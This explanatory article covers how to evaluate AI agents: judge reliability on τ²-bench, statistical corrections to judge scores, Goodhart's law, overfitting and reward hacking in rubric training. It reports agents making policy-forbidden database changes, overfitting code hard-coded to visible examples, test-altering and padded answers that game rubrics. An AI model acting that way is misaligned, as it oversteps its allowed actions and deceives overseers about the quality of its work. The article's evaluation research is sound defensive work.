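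To partly separate the two causes, evaluators can first ask each expert to judge the same pair again some weeks later, without seeing the earlier verdict. If the verdict changes, the difference was probably due to chance or inattention. If two experts disagree, evaluators can then show each of them the other's reasons. An accountant who missed the loan repayment in report A will change her mind when a colleague points it out, but one who wants every forecast to assume that customers pay late probably won't be persuaded by a colleague who prefers to assume the most likely case.

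A disagreement that remains after this may still be an error, because a whole firm can share a bad habit. Past results can sometimes show whether it is. If customers nearly always paid on time, the late-payment forecasts were too pessimistic, though a lender might still want them as a precaution.

Such differences affect how a rubric should be written. Zhang and colleagues kept only criteria on which their annotators had reached consensus, which makes grading more consistent but removes anything that competent people value differently. A public benchmark could instead require what everyone agrees on, such as correct balances, and report separate scores for the prudent and the most likely forecast. A single company doesn't need both scores, because it can ask the person who will use the forecast which kind she wants and put that in the rubric.

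## What automated judges detect and how to correct their scores

Evaluators often use automated judges because they cost far less than experts. In one experiment described below, GPT-4.1 mini graded customer-service conversations for about a quarter of a cent per verdict. Automated judges also tend to reach the same verdict when they grade the same work again, even when that verdict is wrong.

### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

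*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) collected 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, which scores a customer-service agent mainly by comparing the final database with a target state. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini produced 24 conversations for each of 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. GPT-4.1 mini then judged every conversation twice from its transcript.

The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's state-based scoring in only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and failed only 17 of those that the benchmark marked as passes.

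Based on these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. A program that passed every conversation without reading it would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time and given the same verdicts on every run.

State-based scoring is also sometimes wrong, so Im and a colleague read 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled each request correctly, whether it had complied with the company's policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They discussed their disagreements and settled on a final answer for each. Im then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations.

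The state comparison agreed with these human verdicts on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 82% of the time, and the judge agreed 58% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's errors were passes for bad work, which it gave in 40% of conversations, while it rejected good work in 2%. The state comparison passed bad work in 7% and rejected good work in 11%.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had changed the database in a way the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, whether or not its prompt included the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit the prompt, so the judge might have missed something that was cut. But when it graded the full transcripts, it passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

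### One cancelled reservation

In one airline conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy doesn't allow this, so the agent should refuse. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

The benchmark's software marks this conversation as failed because the reservation is still active in the target state but not in the final database. The software doesn't report why the two differ.

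The automated judge passed the agent even though the airline's policy didn't allow the cancellation. The judge's prompt contained the customer's situation and the transcript, including the agent's tool calls, but not the policy or the target state. The prompt showed that the customer wanted a cancellation and got one, but without the policy the judge had no reliable way to tell that it wasn't allowed.

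Missing information can't fully explain such errors, because the policy didn't help the judge with the 11 forbidden changes, which Im and the colleague identified from much the same material.

Im also tested a simple rule that needs no language model. It checks whether the task requires any change to the database and whether the agent made one. This task requires no change, but the agent made one, so the rule labels the cancellation a "premature commitment". The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes.

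The rule doesn't check whether a change was the right one, so it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation. Im and a colleague found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision about the database was wrong. The state comparison caught 40 of them, the rule caught 24 and the judge caught 8. Most of the cases the rule missed were changes that had the wrong content or were made at the wrong time.

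The rule also relies on information that deployed services lack. It takes the first fact from τ²-bench's annotated list of correct actions, and nobody writes such a list for a real customer's request. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for a question about baggage limits, which should never alter a booking, but not for a cancellation, which an airline may allow for some tickets and not for others. Someone would first have to apply the policy to the particular ticket, which is the difficult part of the agent's job.

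Even a complete target state doesn't reveal every violation. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who studied the same airline tasks and found that 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to the data violated the policy even when the final state was correct.

### Do stronger judges do better?

GPT-4.1 mini is a small and fairly old model, so Im also had two stronger models judge the 120 conversations from the full transcripts.

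| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations rejected (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| State comparison | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the other two judges, but it still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all of them but also rejected most of the good work. Those rejections may partly reflect a difference in standards, since Im and the colleague had agreed to accept a conversation if the agent corrected its own mistake before the end, and a judge that applies the policy literally might not.

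None of the judges did significantly better than the simple rule at deciding whether the agent had handled the request correctly. But with only 120 conversations, the study could have missed a fairly large difference between the rule and the best judge. All three judge models come from OpenAI, and newer models may do better. The study is good evidence that changing the model or the prompt can change both the number and the direction of a judge's errors, so a team has to measure them again after each such change.

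### Why agreement figures can mislead

A judge's agreement with people is more informative than its agreement with itself, but it can also look better than it is. If people approve 90% of the work and a judge approves 90% at random, the two agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Im's main judge and the state comparison agree 56.2% of the time. Chance agreement, calculated from their counts, is about 53%, so kappa is only about 0.07.

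In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models. For every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Highly consistent judges often had severe position bias, favouring an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Such a judge can give the same verdict every time if the order stays the same, so evaluators have to swap the answers to expose the bias. Some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on one kind of work may do badly on another.

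Many researchers don't report the figures needed to detect these problems. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

Studies disagree about which biases are common. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that writing style had a much larger effect than answer position. Three of the models were biased toward longer answers, Claude was biased toward shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no length bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that among fifteen judges, the bias toward longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones. Norman and colleagues found very little bias toward longer answers in any of the 21 models they tested.

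A team therefore has to test its own judge, and it can't do so from the judge's verdicts alone. If a judge usually picks the longer answer, it may be biased, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* recommends comparing some verdicts with trusted labels, or showing the judge the same content presented in two ways.

A judge that is usually right can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, which are right on 80. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and it marks the models' wrong answers right because they match. The judge therefore scores A at 95 and B at 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

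In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this reversal always happens when every model being judged gets everything right that the judge does, and more. They also show that a high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias. If a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, its average score for a model can still be 15 points too high or too low. Without further information, such a judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

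### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator can correct a judge's average score with a small sample of expert verdicts. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good work it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad work it rejects.

The judge's observed pass rate includes the good work that it rightly passed and the bad work that it wrongly passed:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

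Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and therefore

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55 passes 70% of 1,000 conversations. The true share of good conversations is (0.70 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50, or 50%. This matches the judge's pass rate, because if 500 conversations are good and 500 are bad, it passes 475 of the good ones and 225 of the bad ones, or 700 in total.

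This judge also understates improvements. If the agent's true pass rate rose from 50% to 60%, the measured rate would rise only from 70% to 75%. In general, the observed change is the true change multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges and adds a margin of error that accounts for sampling error in both the judge's scores and the expert's.

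Dividing by J magnifies any error in the other figures, so the correction works badly for a weak judge. Im's weighted results imply that the main judge had a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.08, so J is about 0.05. The correction is useless for this judge because an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by about 20 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy had a J of about 0.46. It gave the wrong verdict on about a quarter of the conversations, but its false passes and false fails happened to balance, so its raw pass rate of about 57% almost exactly matched the human pass rate.

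### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

estimate = judge's mean on all items + mean of (expert − judge) on the labelled items.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 conversations and passes 70%. An expert and the judge then both grade another 100, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 21 that the expert rejects and rejects 3 that the expert passes, so it passes 18 more of the 100 than the expert does. Subtracting 18 percentage points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 52% for the pass rate.

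The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. The formula that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* adds the uncertainty from the two samples:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + (0.24 − 0.18²) / 100) ≈ 0.048.

Here 0.24 is the share of labelled conversations on which the judge was wrong. If the evaluator had ignored the judge and used only the expert's 100 verdicts, 52 of them passes, the standard error would have been √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or 0.050. The judge's 1,000 verdicts therefore reduced the standard error about as much as nine more expert labels would have.

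The judge's uncorrected score would have been 70%, with a standard error of 0.014. Grading more conversations would have reduced the standard error, but the score would still have been about 18 points too high.

Suppose a better judge is wrong on only 6 of the 100, with 4 false passes and 2 false fails, and passes 54% of the 1,000 conversations. The estimate is 0.54 − 0.02 = 0.52, as before, but the standard error falls to 0.029. Without a judge, an evaluator would need about 300 expert labels to get the same precision.

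A tuned version of the method, called PPI++, reduces the weight of the judge's verdicts when they don't track the expert's closely. For these two examples, the published formulas give an estimate of 0.52 in every case, with the following standard errors.

| Method | Judge wrong on 24 of 100 | Judge wrong on 6 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.081 | 0.032 |
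| Prediction-powered inference | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| PPI++ | 0.043 | 0.027 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on real votes by people comparing two chatbots' answers, keeping a tenth of the votes (about 40 to 50 for each pair of chatbots) as labels and treating the rest as unknown. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity and specificity correction. A standard calculation gives a width of about 0.25 for the human labels alone, so these judges seem to have added little or no precision. Correction was still much better than using the raw verdicts, whose intervals for some pairs of chatbots never contained the true result in 1,000 random splits of the data.

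### How many expert labels can a judge save?

How far an automated judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed depends on how closely its verdicts correlate with the expert's, and even an unlimited number of verdicts can't make up for a weak correlation. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its scores with expert labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction exceeded half only when one of the best models judged a much weaker one.

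This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. It may matter less when grading is easier than doing the work, for example when the judge has a reference solution.

Current judges are often not accurate enough to help with open-ended comparisons. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots, close to the 66% agreement between GDPval's automated grader and its experts. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on such comparisons. With the sensitivity and specificity correction, none gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to improve precision.

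A team can cheaply check whether its judge is worth using by having experts label 100 random items and calculating the standard error with and without the judge. It can then decide whether to improve the judge or pay for more labels.

### When a correction misleads

These corrections assume that the expert labels a random sample. If a company asks its expert to review only conversations that led to complaints, the judge's false passes will be more common there than in ordinary conversations, and the correction will make the agent look too bad. A similar problem arises if the expert reviews the cases the judge is least certain about. Those reviews may be the best way to find faults, but the evaluator can't simply add them to the random sample. The evaluator can instead choose some kinds of case more often, record each case's probability of being chosen, and weight the results accordingly.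 According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI still assume that earlier results don't affect which items people label, although newer ones relax this assumption.

The judge's errors also have to stay the same between the labelled sample and the work being scored. Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to stay constant, while the other method's formula requires constant sensitivity and specificity. In the first example, prediction-powered inference subtracted 18 points. Suppose the next version of the agent gets 80% of conversations right and the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. The judge will pass about 84%. If the team subtracts the old 18 points, it will report 66%, while the formula will correctly give 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for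 this reason.

A new agent may also change the judge's sensitivity and specificity, for instance by writing more convincing messages when it has failed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma did 4.8 points better. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points worse. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction made the error much larger, and the interval wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma.

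The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). When Fiedler used PPI++ with separate labels for each model, the estimate correctly showed Gemma ahead but put its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. He recommends that evaluators report J for each model, along with the difference and its uncertainty, and make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. A team comparing two versions of an agent should therefore have experts label a random sample from each.

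Finally, the corrections treat the expert's verdict as the truth. They estimate how often an expert would approve the work, so a fault that experts overlook stays hidden in the corrected score. If experts disagree, the result also depends on whose verdicts the team uses. Before discussing their differences, Im and the colleague agreed in 84% of conversations on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with the policy. After they clarified the criterion and judged policy compliance again, they agreed in 74%.

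A corrected average also leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. An airline that learns its true success rate is 52%, not 70%, still doesn't know which customers wrongly lost a reservation. A random sample may miss the most serious failures if they are rare. With the benchmark's ordinary agents, forbidden changes occurred in 19.3% of Im's airline conversations but only 0.8% of the retail ones, so 100 random retail conversations would contain about one. To find such changes, a shop has to search its records, for example by having staff check every large refund against the policy.

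## What happens when agents are trained or chosen on the criteria

Expert labels show how closely a judge's scores match the quality of the work done by the agents the experts checked. Developers then use these scores to train an agent or choose its next version, and both uses can weaken the match.

Researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from French-colonial Hanoi, where an extermination programme paid a bounty for each rat tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

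### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

- *Regressional.* Choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for noise. A team that tries 20 sets of instructions for an agent and keeps the top scorer will probably keep one that had a lucky run.
- *Extremal.* Optimisation pushes the work into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary answers to medical questions, longer ones may well be more helpful, but an answer of 10,000 characters can bury the advice to call an ambulance.
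- *Causal.* The evaluator acts on something that accompanies good work but doesn't cause it. Good coding agents may run a project's tests several times before submitting a patch. If a developer rewards the number of test runs, the agent may run one test ten times and leave the bug in place.
- *Adversarial.* Someone or something with different goals from the evaluator's games the measure. An agent trained only to pass tests may alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

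### How much of the top score is luck

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a team tests several versions of an agent, and each version's score is its true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, a version's score overstates its quality on average by

(score − average score) × noise variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from noise. Suppose the versions' true pass rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On 150 pass-or-fail tasks, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so noise makes up 16 ÷ (9 + 16), or 64%, of the variance. On 600 tasks, the noise's standard deviation falls to about 2 points and its share of the variance to 31%.

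| Versions tested | Tasks | Expected top score | True quality of that version | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 69% | 63% | 6 points |
| 200 | 150 | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| 20 | 600 | 67% | 65% | 2 points |

Testing 200 versions instead of 20 raises the top score by about 4 points but the quality of the chosen version by less than 2. Testing the original 20 versions on 600 tasks finds a version about as good as the one chosen from 200, with fewer than half as many trials, and its score is much less inflated.

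Choosing the top scorer still makes sense because that version is better than the average one. The team only has to expect less of it than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning gives the correction. The formula above applies such a correction by pulling a high score back towards the average.

The calculation assumes that very large errors are rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that this assumption is critical. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is more likely when errors have a long tail, meaning that extreme ones are fairly common.

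Suppose one in 100 versions of an agent has a trick that earns full marks for no work. A team that tests 10 versions has about a 10% chance of including one with the trick. A team that tests 500 has a 99% chance, and it will then choose a worthless agent because it has the top score.

Selection only affects which version of the agent the team keeps. Overfitting changes the agent itself, so that it handles the examples used in its development but not other cases. New cases can expose both problems, even with the same grader. They may not expose an agent that exploits the grader, because the exploit can work on new cases too. To find such an exploit, the team needs a different grader or a person who examines the work.

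### Fitting the visible examples

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measured overfitting by having coding agents build other agents. Each coding agent, or builder, received a written requirement and, for most tasks, two example cases. It could submit its work repeatedly and get scores and feedback on the examples. The researchers then froze the agent it had built and ran it on six hidden cases. A language model graded most tasks against a rubric.

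Ten of the 25 tasks required building a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Five builders attempted each of these tasks. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the builder ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100, but those agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

One builder, based on the model Qwen3.6, wrote an agent for analysing databases. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), the agent's 2,073 lines of code recognised phrases from the two examples and contained queries prepared for them. The agent scored 96 at the end of development. On the six hidden cases, it failed to recognise five of the requests and looked for a table that didn't exist on the sixth.

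Overfitting explains only part of the drop from over 90 to 9.9. The hidden cases deliberately included requirements that the builder had in writing but that neither example covered, so an agent could fail because the builder had never implemented them. Many of the new agents also crashed or ran out of time. Across all recorded attempts, 58% of the runs on hidden cases produced no valid output to grade. Whatever the cause, a customer would have received an agent that didn't work after a demonstration that suggested it did.

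Another five tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the builder had to improve a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. The improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Part of that difference comes from the researchers keeping the version with the best visible score. But they also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 attempts. In one, the builder matched keywords to prepared instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. That agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

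Hiding all the examples would not have helped. In a separate experiment on the PDF task, all three agents built without examples scored zero, while those built with two examples averaged 34.3. When the task was making presentations, two examples raised the average from 4.2 to 33.5. Four examples gave no further gain on the PDF task and lowered the score on the presentation task, but with only three builds per condition, Wang and colleagues can't show that extra examples do harm. They also didn't test the newest models as builders, and those may overfit less.

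### Training on a rubric

When developers train a model on rubrics, the model writes several answers to each prompt, an automated judge scores them, and the scores serve as the reward. The two studies below used fairly small models that answer questions rather than act as agents, but developers can train agents in the same way.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

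At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met all three stronger models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% during science training. With the better judge, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for statements that the answer only implied, or accepted something related but different.

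Better judging solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the better judge, the three strong models picked the trained model's answers over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

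Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding additions. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could become misleading or bloated. Their evidence is a correlation, since they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

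*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but attributes more of it to adding up the points. In its main experiment, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate physician-written criteria not used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

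The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion. This recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. A fuller version of the method, which also cancels a group's credit for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's score, perhaps partly because the method adds up the points for the different groups. However, the untrained model's answers were cautious and omitted most of what the detailed rubrics required.

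A developer can check for this weakness before training. The researchers edited 300 answers and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore earn a higher reward by adding details, even if it drops the advice the patient needs.

Language models did the grading in both studies. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong models agreed fairly well with human experts on individual criteria, but this agreement doesn't show that clinicians would have preferred the untrained models' answers overall.

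### Checkable and open-ended work

According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review explanation, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, anyone who judges an agent's ability at open-ended work by its coding scores will overestimate it by more each year.

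They support this with a study that all three helped write. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing credits. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

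The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticised its choice of data and experiments and said its conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. Automated reviewers had already raised many of the same problems during the project, but the agent mostly added caveats instead of changing its approach. It stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent.

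Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced much the same failures, so the first scaffold probably wasn't the main cause. The study is evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but it can't show that the gap is growing because it didn't follow agents over time.

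In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people often confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He cites a benchmark on which models and experts score more than a thousand conceptual arguments in fields such as philosophy. The models have steadily improved at matching the experts' scores, and on the current trend they would equal human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

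This is compatible with METR's finding that models still grade philosophical arguments worse than people do. It is evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the result, but weaker evidence that the gap is closing, because a model can improve quickly at legal work and still improve faster at coding. Some of Todd's examples also have measurable scores that developers could train on, and matching an expert's rating of an argument may be easier than writing a good argument.

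### Do gains carry over to other measures?

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which suggests that developers don't usually improve one by sacrificing the others. In the comparison of 53 models by Desai and colleagues, described earlier, models ranked in much the same order on tests of reasoning as on tests of knowledge. But the rankings could agree because larger models with better training data usually do better on both. A developer who then trains such a model hard on one test may improve only that score. Experiments that measure the same model before and after training on a criterion provide better evidence.

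For *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each field with ordinary rubrics, the method that did so badly on the physicians' criteria. They then tested the copies on benchmarks outside the training data.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (writing) | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 51.8 | 62.9 |
| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | 12.9 | 17.3 |
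| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 65.2 | 62.6 |

Most of these scores rose, including the one on GPQA, whose questions have known answers. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judges preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every pair, but both preferred the untrained model in medicine. Training on a rubric can therefore improve work in one field and harm it in another, while the training score rises in both.

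*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems, using integrity checks to look for faults such as misreported results. GPT-6 Astra passed every check on 11 problems and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 4, and the earlier Claude models on none. Developers probably hadn't trained the agents on these particular checks, so the newer models' gains are unlikely to come from fitting them.

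Nearly all the agents' overall scores were still zero under the strictest rule, but the research wasn't necessarily worthless. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agents did not supply adequate records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Hidden tests, changing criteria and independent graders each address different faults.

| Remedy | What it can expose | What it can miss |
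|---|---|---|
| Hidden cases, used once | Lucky winners and overfitted agents | Exploits that work on any case |
| New cases or criteria over time | Memorised answers and learned tricks | Faults that every version of the criteria omits |
| A different grader with the same criteria | Credit that the training grader gave by mistake | Gaps in the criteria |
| Reviewers who don't use the criteria | Gaps in the criteria | Faults that the reviewers also overlook |

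In the earlier calculation, the winner of 20 versions would score about 63% on average on 150 new tasks, instead of 69%. If the team runs all 20 versions on the hidden tasks and chooses again by those scores, the new winner's score will again be too high. Hidden tests therefore become less reliable as a team uses them to choose versions, even if nobody sees the questions. The team can avoid this by choosing the version first and using the hidden tasks only to measure it.

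Replacing the evaluation cases regularly helps when solutions have leaked, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. But it makes scores from different dates harder to compare, so each time the cases change, a team needs to run the old and new agents on both the old and new sets.

Changing the criteria during training is harder to get right. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that a fixed rubric doesn't adapt to exploits, while a rubric that changes during training adapts only to behaviour the model has already shown. Its method therefore simulates exploits beforehand and repairs the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises criteria in response to the model's errors while keeping the rubric's original requirements. It checks the result with three stronger judges on a separate test set, because a rising score is hard to interpret when the criteria keep changing.

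An independent grader should also come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family measured a smaller loss on the physicians' criteria than an unrelated judge did, so using only the related judge would have underestimated the loss.

Running panels of strong judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper way to tell when to stop. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrank as the model learned what the rubric required. When the model was trained with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, near the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. The method can detect that learning has stalled,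 but not that the rubric omits a requirement.

To find requirements missing from the rubric, people who know or use the work have to review it without the rubric. A clinic could have dietitians read 50 of the trained agent's meal plans and say which they would give to a patient. If the developers then use those verdicts as a reward to train the next version, they need new plans and preferably different dietitians to test it, because it may have learned what the first group tends to approve.

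## Do scores predict results in use?

The link between score and quality has to hold in actual use as well as during training and selection. Reviewers who read an agent's work before release can't test whether it holds in use, so someone has to compare agents' scores with what happened when people relied on the agents' work.

### How to estimate predictive validity

To test whether scores predict results in use, the evaluator first chooses the tasks, the grader, the scaffold and the number of trials, and records every agent's score before seeing any outcomes. An evaluator who can still adjust the grader after seeing the outcomes can fit it to them, and then agreement between scores and outcomes proves little. The evaluator next chooses an outcome that matters for the decision, such as whether a customer had to call again within a week, and calculates how closely the scores correlate with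 it.

A study can compare scores with results in use across agents or across tasks. A company choosing an agent needs to know whether agents with higher scores have fewer repeat calls. If the company is deciding which requests to leave to its staff, it needs to know whether a given agent does better with customers on the kinds of request where it scored higher. A benchmark can help with one of these decisions but not the other.

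The usual measure is a correlation. For rankings without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's rank by score and its rank by outcome. Like a ranking, a correlation ignores the level of the scores.

### Why a good benchmark can show a weak correlation

Both the score and the outcome contain noise. Independent noise doesn't change how the two vary together on average, but it spreads out each of them, and a correlation divides the shared variation by both spreads. If reliability is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between agents, then

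observed correlation = true correlation × √(score reliability × outcome reliability).

Suppose the true correlation between benchmark and outcome is 0.8, the benchmark's reliability is 0.9, and the outcome's reliability is only 0.5 because few customers used each agent. The evaluator should expect an observed correlation of 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54. With nine times as many customers per agent, the outcome's noise variance would fall to a ninth and its reliability would rise to 0.9. The expected correlation would then be 0.72, although neither the benchmark nor the agents had changed.

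The fewer agents a study includes, the more uncertain its result. By a standard calculation, an observed correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.87 with 10 agents, and 0.31 to 0.71 with 50. Few companies have 50 agents to release to customers, so most studies of this kind are too small to distinguish a poor benchmark from a good one.

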